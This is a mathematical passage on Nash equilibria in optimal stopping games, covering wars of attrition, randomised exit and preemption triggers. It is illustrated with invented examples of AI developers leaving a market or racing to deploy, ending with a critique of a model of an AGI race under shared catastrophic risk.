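The proof begins with player 2's best reply when player 1 commits to stopping at $a$. Player 2 then faces a single-player stopping problem in which it receives $F_2(a)$ if $X$ falls to $a$. To make this problem easy to draw, we divide every payoff by $\varphi$ and plot it against $y=\psi/\varphi$, where $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are the decreasing and increasing solutions of $\tfrac12\sigma^2u''+\mu u'=ru$ ($1/x$ and $x^2$ for the process used here). The value of waiting is a linear combination of $\varphi$ and $\psi$, so it becomes a straight line.

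Player 2's best reply is now given by the line that starts at the point for $F_2(a)$ and touches the curve for $L_2$ without crossing it. They touch at player 2's boundary, and this tangency is smooth fit. The tangency also determines the line's slope, which generally differs from the slope of the $F_2$ curve at the starting point, creating the kink at the rival's boundary.

With hats for rescaled payoffs, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the players' boundaries on the new scale, the two tangency conditions, which must be solved together, are

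$$\hat L_1(y_1)-\hat F_1(y_2)=\hat L_1'(y_1)\,(y_1-y_2),$$

$$\hat L_2(y_2)-\hat F_2(y_1)=\hat L_2'(y_2)\,(y_2-y_1).$$

De Angelis and colleagues show that each player has exactly one best reply to any relevant boundary of the other, and that this reply varies continuously with that boundary. They then take each possible boundary for player 2, find player 1's best reply, and check whether player 2 would change its boundary in response. Player 2 would move its boundary up at one end of the range and down at the other. Because the replies vary continuously, there is a boundary in between that player 2 would keep, so at least one equilibrium exists.

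Under these conditions, a pair of boundaries in the permitted ranges is an equilibrium if and only if it solves both equations. The conditions on the payoffs exclude false solutions that a modeller would otherwise have to check for. Under the theorem's precise smoothness rule, player 1's value is continuous everywhere, and its slope is continuous at every state up to player 2's boundary but not necessarily across it.

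To prove uniqueness, De Angelis and colleagues add further conditions on the second-stopper payoffs. Under these conditions, one player's best reply rises and the other's falls as the opponent's boundary rises, so the two reply curves cross only once. This excludes other pairs of thresholds but not equilibria with a different structure. The 2024 work on random stopping dates also allows for several solutions to its coupled equations, but proves there is at most one when its game becomes zero-sum.

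Attard (2017), in *Nash equilibrium in nonzero-sum games of optimal stopping for Brownian motion*, finds equilibria for games on a Brownian motion that moves between 0 and 1 and ends when it hits either endpoint. She extends Peskir's picture to two ropes above two obstacles, with each rope constrained to pass through certain regions. She calls the slope condition "double smooth fit", meaning that each player's value function is smooth at that player's own boundary, but not necessarily at the other player's. She assumes this condition, solves the resulting equations and then verifies the solution, whereas De Angelis and colleagues derive the condition from the shape of the payoffs. Attard (2018), in *Nonzero-sum games of optimal stopping for Markov processes*, treats a wider class of processes and pairs double smooth fit with double continuous fit.

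### Two developers with opposite reasons to leave

Suppose $X$ measures the general capability of AI models, scaled to equal developer 1's yearly revenue. Developer 1 has costs of 1 a year, so it earns $X-1$ and wants to leave when $X$ is low. Developer 2 has a fixed income of 1 a year and legal liability of $X$ a year, so it earns $1-X$ and wants to leave when $X$ is high. The first to leave gets nothing, and the other wins a contract, worth 33.14 if the winner is developer 1 and 10.04 if it is developer 2. These values make the boundaries round numbers.

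If neither could hope for the other's exit, developer 1 would leave at 0.5 and developer 2 at 2. With the prizes, developer 1 leaves at 0.4 and developer 2 at 2.2. Between these boundaries their values are

$$v_1(x)=10x-10+\frac{2.133}{x}+4.167x^2,\qquad v_2(x)=10-10x+\frac{1.467}{x}+2.342x^2.$$

The table lists each value function's level at each boundary and its slope just inside and just outside the interval where both developers wait.

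| Developer | Boundary | Value | Slope inside | Slope outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 (its own) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.2 (its rival's) | 33.14 | 27.89 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 (its own) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 (its rival's) | 10.04 | −17.29 | 0 |

The theorem of De Angelis and colleagues doesn't quite cover this example. Developer 1 may want to leave at any $X$ below 1 and developer 2 at any $X$ above 1, so the two ranges touch at 1. A direct check closes the gap. For developer 1, taking 2.2 as given:

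1. Staying is worth at least as much as leaving. The curve $v_1$ starts at 0 with zero slope and bends upward throughout, so it is positive between the boundaries. From 2.2 upward the rival leaves, and 33.14 is better than nothing.
2. Between the boundaries, $v_1$ satisfies the equation that balances expected change, profit and required return.
3. Below 0.4, developer 1 would lose more than 0.6 a year by staying, so a further wait doesn't pay.
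4. The only kink in $v_1$ is at 2.2, where the rival's exit ends the game, so the kink doesn't affect the proof of optimality. The value is also bounded between the boundaries.

The same argument applies to developer 2. Its curve touches zero at 2.2 and bends upward, and above 2.2 the developer would lose more than 1.2 a year by staying. The two rules are therefore best replies to each other from every starting state, so they form a Markov-perfect equilibrium.

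The prizes make both developers accept larger losses before they leave. At $X=1$, where both break even, the game is worth 6.30 to developer 1 and 3.81 to developer 2, compared with 2.50 each if the rival never left. Because $X$ has no drift, the chance that it rises from 1 to 2.2 before falling to 0.4 is $(1-0.4)/(2.2-0.4)$, or one third, so developer 1 leaves first with probability two thirds. In this game the payoffs determine who leaves in each state, but which of those states $X$ reaches first is random.

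### What the kink measures

De Angelis and colleagues derive a formula for how far a player's best boundary moves when its rival's boundary moves slightly. The movement is proportional to the size of the kink at the rival's boundary. If the value had the same slope as $F$ there, a small shift in the rival's boundary would not change the player's best reply to first order.

In the example, if developer 2 moved its boundary from 2.2 to 2.3, developer 1 would move its own from 0.40 to 0.41, giving up slightly sooner because its prize would be further off. Developer 2 is more sensitive to the other's boundary. If developer 1 moved from 0.4 to 0.5, developer 2 would move from 2.20 to 2.29 because its prize would be closer.

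Martyr and Moriarty (2018), in *Nonzero-sum optimal stopping games and generalised Nash equilibrium*, use these sensitivities to test whether an equilibrium is stable. In their test, the players take turns revising their boundaries, each choosing the best reply to the other's latest boundary. After a small disturbance, the boundaries return to the equilibrium if the product of the two sensitivities is less than 1 in absolute value. Here the product is about 0.08. If developer 2 starts at 2, which ignores the rival, developer 1 replies with 0.380, developer 2 with 2.183, developer 1 with 0.398 and developer 2 with 2.199.

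Martyr and Moriarty also prove that, under their smoothness and shape conditions, every threshold equilibrium of a zero-sum game is stable in this sense. This is because the extra smooth fit means there is no kink at the rival's boundary, so both sensitivities are zero.

The sensitivities also show that the example has only one equilibrium pair of thresholds. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires, among other things, a prize for developer 2 below 10. In any equilibrium pair, developer 2's boundary must lie between 2 and 2.3, and in that range developer 1's reply changes so little that the two reply curves can cross only once.

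Martyr and Moriarty's main method is to replace the stopping game with a simpler one in which each player picks a number as its boundary. Each player chooses the boundary that makes the line from its own stopping point to its rival's as steep as possible in its favour. The payoffs don't have to be differentiable, but double smooth fit follows whenever they are. The method also covers games in which the players' possible stopping ranges overlap. In one further type of equilibrium, a player stops when the state is inside an interval and waits above and below it, as in the last example of this section.

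### Two developers in the same shrinking market

In the usual war of attrition, both developers want to leave when business is bad. Suppose each earns $X-1$ a year while both are in the market, a developer left alone earns $2X-1$ a year, and a developer that leaves gets nothing.

The remaining developer's problem comes first, as in any race that continues after one side stops. Alone in the market, a developer leaves at 0.25, and its value above that level is

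$$F(x)=20x-10+\frac{1.25}{x}.$$

Suppose developer 1 expects developer 2 to stay until $X$ falls to 0.25. Developer 1 then faces the same problem as the single developer studied earlier, so it leaves when $X$ falls to 0.5, and its value is $10x-10+2.5/x$. It can't gain by outlasting developer 2, because when $X$ is 0.25 the market is worth nothing even to a sole owner.

Developer 2's value while both are in the market is $10x-10+E/x$. Continuous fit at 0.5 requires this to equal $F(0.5)=2.5$, so $E=3.75$. No slope condition applies at 0.5, because developer 1 chooses that boundary. The slope of developer 2's value is −5 just above 0.5 and 15 just below it. The value never falls below about 2.25 while developer 1 is present, so developer 2 always prefers staying to leaving during that time. Developer 2 leaves later, at 0.25, where $F$ has a slope of zero and smooth fit holds.

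The negative slope means that developer 2 gains as the market gets worse. When $X$ falls from 0.61 to 0.50, developer 2's value rises from 2.25 to 2.50, although it is losing money throughout. The fall brings the rival's exit closer, and that exit doubles developer 2's revenue. At 0.5, this turns a loss of 0.5 a year into break-even. A rise in $X$ improves current revenue but postpones the exit, and close to the boundary the postponement matters more. Above 0.61, developer 2's value rises with $X$. Below 0.5, the rival has already left, so a fall in $X$ can only lower developer 2's value. An AI company's value could therefore rise on bad news about the whole industry if investors expect a competitor to exit first.

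Imposing smooth fit on developer 2's value at $X=0.5$ would make that value much too high. The slope would have to be 15 on both sides, which requires an extra term that grows with $x^2$. Developer 2's value at $X=1$ would then be calculated as 15.4. Its true value there is 3.75, and even with the market to itself it would be worth only 11.25.

### Who leaves

As in the earlier example with two decision dates, swapping the developers' names gives a second equilibrium, in which developer 2 leaves at 0.5 and developer 1 stays. Smooth fit puts the first exit at 0.5 in both equilibria but doesn't determine which developer leaves. At $X=1$, the developer that stays is worth 3.75 and the one that leaves is worth 2.50, so each wants the other to leave. If neither accepts being the one that leaves, they may randomise their stopping times instead.

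De Angelis and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games in which both players want to stop at low states. Each player has a boundary that it would use if its rival never stopped. If these boundaries differ, there is an equilibrium in which the player with the higher boundary stops there and the other never stops first. If they are the same, either player can be the one that stops. De Angelis and colleagues generalise an exit model in which Murto had earlier found equilibria where one player never stops.

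When costs are unequal, the theorem shows that there is an equilibrium in which the weaker developer leaves first, but not that it is the only equilibrium. Suppose developer 1 still has costs of 1 a year and developer 2 has costs of 1.2. If each expects the other to stay, developer 1 leaves at 0.5 and developer 2 at 0.6. In the natural equilibrium, developer 2 leaves at 0.6 and developer 1, which has lower costs, keeps the market.

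The reverse order can also be an equilibrium. Suppose developer 2 expects developer 1 to leave at 0.5. Alone in the market, developer 2 would stay until 0.3, and having the market to itself at 0.5 is worth 1.6. Its value never falls below 1.1 while it waits for developer 1 to leave, so it is willing to stay. Developer 1's best response is then to leave at 0.5, so it withdraws first even though it is the more efficient company.

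One complication arises at low states. Developer 2 would leave at 0.3 even if it had the market to itself, so developer 1 has a reason to hold on if both are somehow still present when $X$ is only slightly higher than that. Solving the coupled equations for this region gives the full strategies:

- Developer 1 leaves when $X$ is between 0.39 and 0.50.
- Developer 2 leaves when $X$ is 0.32 or lower.
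- Between 0.32 and 0.39, both stay and lose money.

Developer 1 therefore stops on an interval. If both developers are in the gap and $X$ recovers to 0.39, developer 1 leaves because its rival's exit is now too remote to wait for. In a race that starts above 0.5, $X$ never reaches the gap while both are present, but the equilibrium still includes what they would do there. Smooth fit holds for developer 1 at both ends of its interval and for developer 2 at 0.32.

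A large enough difference in costs rules out the reverse order, in which the developer with lower costs leaves first. Suppose developer 1 waits for developer 2 to leave at $w$, where $w$ is between 0.25 and 0.5. Developer 1's value above $w$ is $10x-10+A/x$, and continuous fit with $F(w)$ gives $A=10w^2+1.25$. Developer 1 prefers waiting at every state if this curve stays above zero, which requires $A$ to exceed 2.5 and so $w$ to exceed 0.354. A developer with costs of $k$ leaves at $k/4$ even when it is alone. If it also leaves whenever the state is at or below that level with its rival present, then developer 1 always outlasts it once $k$ is above about 1.41. With a cost disadvantage of only 20%, either developer can leave first, depending on which one they both expect to stay.

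## Random stopping when neither developer will go first

Two identical developers in a shrinking market each earn $X-1$ a year while both are present, and a developer left alone earns $2X-1$. In the equilibria described so far, one leaves when $X$ falls to 0.5 and the other stays, although their payoffs are the same. If both use the same strategy in equilibrium, it can't be a fixed threshold.

Suppose both developers plan to leave when $X$ falls to the same level. If that level is above 0.25, either developer can wait a moment longer and take over a market that still has value once its rival leaves. At 0.5, for example, the market is worth 2.5, while leaving is worth nothing. If the common level is 0.25 or lower, the market is worthless by the time the rival leaves, so each developer would do better to leave at 0.5. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2023), in *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*,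 prove more generally that, in equilibrium, two players never both stop for certain in a state where winning is worth more than a player could get against a rival that never stops. Identical developers that behave identically must therefore choose when to leave partly at random.

### The rate at which each developer leaves

A developer using a randomised stopping time draws a random number before the game starts, hidden from its rival, and the number determines which ordinary stopping time it follows. In the discrete-time rules used in *Markovian randomized equilibria for general Markovian Dynkin games in discrete time* (Christensen, Lindensjö and Neumann, 2023), a player stops with a probability that depends on the current state. In continuous time, the probability is replaced by a rate $\lambda(x)$, so a developer in state $x$ stops within a short time $dt$ with probability $\lambda(x)\,dt$.

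Indifference determines the rate. A developer will randomise only if leaving and staying are worth the same, so its value must be zero wherever it randomises. If it stays for a time $dt$, it loses $(1-x)\,dt$. With probability $\lambda(x)\,dt$ its rival leaves, and it then holds the whole market, worth $F(x)=20x-10+1.25/x$. If the rival stays, the developer is back where it was, with a value of zero. The loss and the expected prize must therefore cancel:

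$$\lambda(x)=\frac{1-x}{20x-10+1.25/x}\qquad\text{for } 0.25<x\le 0.5.$$

| State $X$ | Loss per year | Survivor's value | Leaving rate per year | Chance of leaving within a month if $X$ stays there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 1.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.125 | 0.53 | 4.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.167 | 4.20 | 30% |

As the market shrinks, the prize gets smaller and the losses grow, so a developer will stay only if its rival is increasingly likely to leave. The exit rate rises without limit as $X$ approaches 0.25, fast enough that one of the two is certain to leave before $X$ reaches that level.

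Décamps and colleagues give the formula for other payoffs and credit it to earlier work by Steg and by Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon. In the notation of the threshold theorem, with running profits included in the payoffs, developer 1's leaving rate is $-d_2(x)/(F_2(x)-L_2(x))$. The numerator is what developer 2 loses per year by postponing its stop, and the denominator is what developer 2 gains if developer 1 leaves. A developer's leaving rate thus depends on its rival's payoffs, not its own.

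### The upper edge and the cost of delay

Smooth fit still puts the upper edge of the random region at 0.5. Above the edge, neither developer leaves, so each has the value of a developer whose rival never leaves, $10x-10+A/x$. Below the edge, the value is zero. The slopes of these two values match only if the edge is at 0.5. As in the single-developer problem, a lower edge would make the value just above it negative, and a higher edge would leave a kink that made waiting worthwhile. The rival's leaving rate can't remove this kink, because over a short time $dt$ it contributes an amount proportional to $dt$, while the kink contributes a larger amount, proportional to $\sqrt{dt}$.

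Each developer's value at $X=1$ is therefore 2.5, the same as if the rival never left, because the expected losses during the wait offset the expected gain from outlasting the rival. For example, if $X$ stayed at 0.4, the two exit rates would add up to 1.07 a year, and the first exit would take about 0.94 years on average. Over that time, each developer would lose 0.56, which equals the value of an even chance of winning a market worth 1.125.

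### Intensity over an interval and at a point

A leaving rate is not the only way to randomise. Décamps and colleagues show that every randomised strategy that depends only on the current state consists of two parts. One is a set $S$ of states in which the player stops at once. The other is a measure $\nu$ that assigns a stopping intensity to the remaining states. Given the path of $X$, the probability that the player is still in the game at time $t$ is

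$$\mathbf{1}_{\{t<\tau_S\}}\exp\Big(-\int \ell_t^{\,y}\,\nu(dy)\Big),$$

where $\tau_S$ is the first time $X$ enters $S$, and $\ell_t^{\,y}$ is the local time of $X$ at level $y$.

The local time of $X$ at a given level measures how much of its movement has happened there. A diffusion spends zero total time at exactly 0.5, but it returns there so often that the time it spends in a narrow band around 0.5, divided by the band's width, approaches a positive limit as the band shrinks. Local time at 0.5 is this limit multiplied by the variance rate there. It increases only while $X$ is at 0.5, and the exponential turns the accumulated local time into a probability of survival.

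If $\nu$ is zero, the strategy is an ordinary one with fixed boundaries. If $\nu$ is spread over an interval with a density, the player leaves at a rate equal to the density times the variance rate, as in the example above. If $\nu$ is concentrated at a single level $x^*$ with some intensity $a$, the player has a chance of leaving each time $X$ visits $x^*$ and none at nearby levels. Décamps and colleagues obtain this last strategy as the limit of strategies spread over narrower and narrower bands, with the rate of leaving inside the band rising as the band shrinks.

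### The kink from concentrated stopping

Concentrated stopping puts a kink in the rival's value function. Suppose $X$ starts at $x^*$, where developer 1 leaves with intensity $a$. In a short time $dt$, $X$ moves up or down by an average distance $s$, proportional to $\sqrt{dt}$, and its local time at $x^*$ also grows by $s$ on average. Developer 1 therefore leaves with probability of about $as$, in which case developer 2 gains $F_2(x^*)-v_2(x^*)$.

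If developer 1 stays, developer 2's value moves with $X$. Moves up and down are about equally likely, so the average change is half of $s$ times the difference between the slope just above $x^*$ and the slope just below it. Profits and discounting contribute only amounts proportional to $dt$, which are negligible compared with $s$. The value $v_2(x^*)$ already allows for everything developer 2 expects, so the two effects must cancel:

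$$a\,[F_2(x^*)-v_2(x^*)]+\tfrac12\,[v_2'(x^*+)-v_2'(x^*-)]=0.$$

The slope therefore falls by $2a[F_2(x^*)-v_2(x^*)]$ at $x^*$. Developer 2 grows more hopeful that its rival will leave as $X$ approaches $x^*$, where the rival might do so, and less hopeful if $X$ passes $x^*$ and the rival is still there. As $a$ grows without limit, $v_2(x^*)$ approaches $F_2(x^*)$, and $x^*$ becomes an ordinary boundary at which developer 1 is certain to leave.

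The identical developers have an equilibrium of this kind too. Developer 1 leaves at random, but only at 0.5, and developer 2 leaves for certain at 0.354. The figure 0.354 comes from developer 1's indifference: if its rival leaves there, developer 1 is exactly as well off waiting at 0.5 as leaving. Continuous fit and smooth fit at 0.354 then determine developer 2's value up to 0.5, and continuity at 0.5 determines it above:

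$$v_2(x)=10x-10+\frac{1.940}{x}+7.811x^2\ \text{ below }0.5,\qquad v_2(x)=10x-10+\frac{2.917}{x}\ \text{ above }0.5.$$

At 0.5 this value is 0.83, and its slope drops from 10.05 to −1.67. The kink formula gives $a=11.72/(2\times1.67)\approx3.5$. Décamps and colleagues prove that such equilibria exist when market conditions drift upward and a monopoly is sufficiently profitable. $X$ has no drift here, but a direct check confirms the equilibrium, because neither developer's value is ever negative and developer 2 would lose money by staying when $X$ is below 0.354. From any starting state above 0.5, developer 1 leaves first with a probability of about 51%.

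The table compares the developers' values at $X=1$ in three equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 leaves for certain at 0.5 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Developer 1 leaves at random at 0.5, developer 2 for certain at 0.354 | 2.50 | 2.92 | 5.42 |
| Both leave at random between 0.25 and 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 |

More randomness means more delay, and the total falls. Décamps and colleagues find the same ranking in their general version of the duopoly.

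### Small differences between developers

The equilibrium in which both developers randomise over an interval disappears if they differ at all. Suppose developer 2's costs are 1.2 a year instead of 1. Under smooth fit, the upper edge of the interval is then 0.5 for developer 1 and 0.6 for developer 2. Between 0.5 and 0.6, developer 2 would be indifferent between staying and leaving only if developer 1 might leave there, but developer 1 never leaves above 0.5. Developer 2 would therefore strictly prefer to leave, so randomisation fails, starting at the upper end of the interval.

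Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, study unequal players whose payoffs vary randomly. According to Décamps and colleagues, they concluded that only equilibria without randomisation remain, so no costly waiting contest takes place. Décamps and colleagues reject this conclusion because it leaves out concentrated stopping. They prove that when the players' stand-alone boundaries differ, all randomisation above the highest state of certain exit takes place at isolated levels. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022) sketch the reason in an earlier version, *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*. Wherever the rival has no chance of leaving, a player's value follows the usual equation for waiting, and that curve can touch the payoff from stopping only at separate points. If there are several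 such levels, they alternate between the players, so neither is always in the stronger position.

The equilibrium with one random level still exists with this difference in costs. Developer 2 still leaves at 0.354, because that level depends on developer 1's payoffs. But developer 2 now loses more while it waits, so it will wait only if developer 1 is more likely to leave. The intensity at 0.5 therefore rises from 3.5 to about 20, and developer 1, the more efficient company, leaves first with a probability of about 85%. Once developer 2's costs exceed about 1.3, it would not wait until 0.354 even if developer 1 were certain to leave at 0.5, so this equilibrium no longer exists.

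The isolated levels arise from modelling $X$ as a diffusion. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson showed in 1988 that when payoffs change predictably over time, unequal players can randomise over an interval of dates. A modeller who replaces a noisy forecast of AI revenue with a smooth one therefore gets a different kind of equilibrium.

Share prices also behave differently under the two kinds of randomisation. When identical developers randomise over an interval, both companies' values stay at what they would get by leaving, however $X$ moves. With one random level and equal costs, their values move in opposite directions whenever $X$ is between 0.354 and 0.54. If developer 1 leaves at 0.5, developer 2's value jumps from 0.83 to 2.5. Décamps and colleagues point out that an investor can't profit by selling developer 2's shares at each peak, because the risk of this jump exactly offsets the expected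 gain from the falls.

### When an equilibrium exists

Two papers from 2024 show that a war of attrition on a one-dimensional diffusion has a Markov-perfect equilibrium if players may randomise. Their results require little more than continuous payoffs, limits on payoff growth and a second-stopper payoff that is never below the first-stopper payoff. The earlier threshold theorem of De Angelis and colleagues required conditions on the shape of the payoffs.

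Christensen and Schultz (2024), in *On the existence of Markovian randomized equilibria in Dynkin games*, start with a simpler game in which players may stop only at a finite number of levels. A strategy is then a list of intensities, one for each level, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives an equilibrium. They add more and more levels and show that some of the resulting equilibria converge to an equilibrium of the original game. Their first theorem covers a process on a bounded interval that stays at an endpoint once it gets there, and it requires the two payoffs to be equal at the endpoints. Their second covers processes that never reach the ends of their range, such as geometric Brownian motion. They also let the two players have different discount rates.

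Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2024), in *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition*, treat only processes of this latter type, with one discount rate, and work directly with the original game. This is difficult because an average of two state-dependent strategies may not be state-dependent. Suppose a developer tosses a coin at the start to choose whether to leave at a rate of 1 or 3. The longer it stays, the more likely it is to have chosen 1, so its chance of leaving depends on how long it has already stayed. Kakutani's theorem requires sets that contain all such averages, so Décamps and colleagues use a theorem by Eilenberg and Montgomery that doesn't have this requirement.

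Neither theorem implies that the equilibrium is unique or that it involves randomisation. Christensen and Schultz's method suggests a way to compute equilibria, but Décamps and colleagues note that it is unknown whether every equilibrium is a limit of equilibria on finite sets of levels.

Some games do require randomisation. In an example by Décamps and colleagues, $X$ moves between 0 and 1 like a probability that people revise as noisy evidence arrives, and there is no discounting. Player 1 would want to stop only in the middle of the range and player 2 only towards the ends. Without randomisation, their plans go round in a circle:

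- If player 1 is going to stop somewhere in the middle, player 2 has a reason to hold out, and stops only once $X$ is at or below ¼, or at or above ¾. Waiting for this is worth more to player 1 than stopping, so player 1 never stops.
- If player 1 never stops, player 2 stops earlier, at ⅓ and ⅔. Player 1's prize is then smaller than what it gets by stopping at ½, so it does stop.

In the equilibrium, player 1 stops at ½ with a finite intensity, and player 2 stops at a level between ¼ and ⅓ and at its mirror image. That level makes player 1 indifferent between stopping and waiting at ½, and the kink formula gives the intensity that makes player 2 willing to wait until that level. The game also has a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, but it depends on history. Player 1 threatens never to stop if player 2 fails to stop when it is supposed to, but player 1 would not want to carry out that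 threat.

Zero-sum games are easier in this respect. *Strategic Randomization* (Christensen, 2025) reports that they have state-dependent randomised strategies arbitrarily close to equilibrium, whichever player prefers to stop first.

### What randomness could mean for a lab

Taken literally, a mixed equilibrium requires a developer's board to use a random device to decide whether to close the business. This is implausible, and in the theory the board has no reason to choose the equilibrium leaving rate, because a developer that is willing to randomise does equally well with any other rate in the same states, including zero. The equilibrium rate is the one that keeps the rival indifferent, so if the rival's losses rise, the developer must become more likely to leave even though its own business hasn't changed.

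The randomness could instead describe what the rival doesn't know. A developer may have definite reasons for staying or leaving, such as the patience of its investors or the results of unpublished safety tests. Its exit looks random to a rival that can't see these reasons. Décamps and colleagues point to a model by Kwon and Palczewski in which each player has private information and follows a definite rule. The private information replaces the random draw, and each player's leaving rate depends on both $X$ and the rival's beliefs.

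These interpretations lead to different predictions. If a developer really randomises at a rate that depends only on $X$, its rival learns nothing from how long it has stayed, and it is as likely to leave at 0.4 on the tenth visit as on the first. If it has a lasting private reason to stay, each visit to 0.4 without leaving makes it look more determined, as with the coin toss. The rival should then become more pessimistic about outlasting it and may give up at a level of $X$ where it once stayed. A single boundary in $X$ no longer describes the rival's behaviour, because the state now includes the rival's beliefs. The simple rates in the table fit better if a developer's reasons keep changing, for instance because each month's decision depends on new internal results that are of little use in predicting the next month's.

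## Equilibrium boundaries when each developer wants to deploy first

When the first release captures the customers, the first-stopper payoff $L$ exceeds the second-stopper payoff $F$. Competition to deploy first then lowers the boundary to the state where $L = F$. Smooth fit, which locates the boundary for a lone developer, doesn't determine this boundary.

The numerical examples are again invented and use the same driftless process and discount rate as before. Let $X$ be the value of the market for a new model, in billions of dollars. Deploying costs 1, and the model works with probability 0.9. The first to deploy gets the whole market if its model works, and the other gets nothing, so $L(x)=0.9x-1$ and $F=0$. A developer without a rival would break even by deploying at $X=1.11$ but would wait until $X$ reached 2.22.

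### How the planned date falls

Suppose both developers plan to deploy at 2.22, and a coin toss decides which of them deploys first. Each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A developer that deploys at 2.21 instead is certain to be first and expects 0.99. Its rival can work this out and plan for 2.20. At any planned level well above 1.11, deploying slightly earlier makes a developer certain to be first and barely reduces the payoff from being first. The undercutting ends at 1.11, where the leader's payoff $L$ and the follower's payoff $F$ are both zero. Below that level, each developer would rather let the other go first.

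Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption equalises the two firms' gains in this way. They also found that the result does not generally extend to races with more than two firms. The result depends on firms being unable to commit to adoption dates in advance. In Jennifer Reinganum's earlier work, firms did commit in advance, and they did not undercut each other.

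The preemption trigger $x_P$ therefore solves

$$L(x_P)=F(x_P).$$

Continuous fit still holds, but the slopes of the value and the deployment payoff usually differ at the boundary. In the example, both developers' values are zero below 1.11, while the payoff from deploying has a slope of 0.9. A kink like this would give a lone developer a reason to wait, but a developer with a rival would lose the market by waiting as soon as $X$ rises.

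*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) notes that a firm is willing to invest at the trigger only because its rival would otherwise do so. According to *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014), the leader must also be sure of going first, and the follower must be sure that the two won't stop at once.

Ties matter most when a race begins above its trigger, for example because both developers acquire the same capability in the same month. Imagine a rapid series of rounds in which each developer deploys with probability $\alpha$ until at least one has done so. A developer that deploys gets the tie payoff $M$ with probability $\alpha$ and $L$ otherwise. It is indifferent between deploying and holding back if this is worth $F$, so

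$$\alpha=\frac{L-F}{L-M}.$$

*Quick or Persistent?* (2015) uses this formula and describes the chance of a tie as the cost of preemption, because it lowers the expected payoff to $F$. In the example, $L$ is 0.8 at $X=2$. If developers that tie each pay the full cost and split the market, $M$ is −0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.89, so they deploy simultaneously with probability 80%. When $X$ reaches the trigger from below, there is no tie, and each developer leads with probability one half.

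Smooth fit can still hold elsewhere in a preemption game. In one of Steg's cases, both firms want to lead only within a middle range of demand, because in a stronger market the second firm would follow at once. A firm with a profitable existing product may wait above that range for demand to grow further. If demand instead falls into the range, preemption begins. Because of this risk, the firm invests much earlier than it otherwise would. Smooth fit holds at the upper demand level where the firm chooses to invest, provided this level is below the one at which both firms would invest together. It doesn't hold at the edge of the preemption range.

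### When both developers can wait

Fudenberg and Tirole found that even when going first has an advantage, both firms can adopt late together in equilibrium if the gain from preemption is small enough. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, working paper 2000, published 2002) works out when this happens in a race for a patent of uncertain value. A firm pays $K$ to start research and then makes the discovery at a hazard rate $h$. The second firm to start can still win the patent.

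The firm that starts first searches alone for a while. But starting also begins the patent race, because the rival's chance of winning starts to shrink and the rival responds sooner. Each firm may therefore hold back to avoid provoking the other. Weeds compares the leader's value with the value of waiting for the best moment to start together. If leading is worth more in at least one state, preemption is the only equilibrium outcome. Otherwise, joint delay is also an equilibrium, and both firms prefer it. Her numerical results suggest that delay is more likely when the patent's value is more volatile, discovery is slower or the discount rate is higher.

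When discovery is very fast, the leader starts as soon as it breaks even. For the process used here, with $K=1$ and $h=0.2$, a lone firm breaks even at a patent value of 1.5 but waits until the value reaches 3 to start. With a rival, joint delay isn't an equilibrium, and the first firm starts at about 1.72, which is above break-even because coming second still has some value.

Steg also finds that two firms can both hold back a new product if the first launch would take away revenue that the other firm already earns. AI developers with profitable current models may be in this position.

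### A race with a shared disaster

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies the preemption argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Two countries can each pay $I$ to deploy it. With probability $p$ the system is safe, and the leader gets a share $1-S$ of its value $X$ while the follower gets $S$. Otherwise a disaster costs each of them $D$, whichever one deployed. The payoffs are

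$$L(x)=(1-S)px-(1-p)D-I,\qquad F(x)=Spx-(1-p)D.$$

The expected disaster cost $(1-p)D$ appears in both, so it cancels when $L=F$. This leaves

$$x_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)p}.$$

The leader breaks even, with $L=0$, at

$$x_B=\frac{I+(1-p)D}{(1-S)p}.$$

Tan calls the states between these levels the "suicide region", because countries deploy there although they expect to lose by it. The condition he prints for this region to exist contains $X$ itself, but whether one fixed level is below another can't depend on the current state. Setting $x_P<x_B$ and multiplying out gives $SI<(1-2S)(1-p)D$, so the correct condition, for $S$ below one half, is

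$$D>\frac{SI}{(1-2S)(1-p)}.$$

If the winner takes everything, any positive disaster cost is enough.

Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment instead of using smooth fit. He argues that his thresholds therefore hold for any process $X$ might follow. This is true of the preemption trigger, which comes from comparing two payoffs in the same state. But a country without a rival would not deploy at break-even, because doing so would give up the value of waiting. For the process used here, smooth fit puts that country's boundary at twice the break-even level. The table uses $S=0$, $p=0.9$ and $I=1$.

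| Disaster cost $D$ | Preemption trigger | Break-even | Trigger without a rival | Chance of ever deploying without a rival, from $X=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 45% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 4.44 | 22.5% |
| 100 | 1.11 | 12.2 | 24.4 | 4% |

With a rival, the chance of deployment from $X=1$ is 90% in every row. Rivalry distorts the deployment boundary by more than the gap between preemption and break-even. When $D$ is 10, it lowers the boundary from 4.44 to 1.11, while the break-even level is 2.22.

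With $D=10$, the trigger is 1.11, where leading and following are both worth −1. Below the trigger, each country's value is $-0.81x^2$, which reaches −1 at 1.11 with a slope of −1.8, while the payoff from deploying has a slope of 0.9 there. A country's value falls as AGI becomes more valuable, because deployment gets closer and brings an expected loss. Both countries would be better off if neither could ever deploy. At the trigger, each would like to wait and see whether $X$ falls, but a country that waits immediately becomes the follower.

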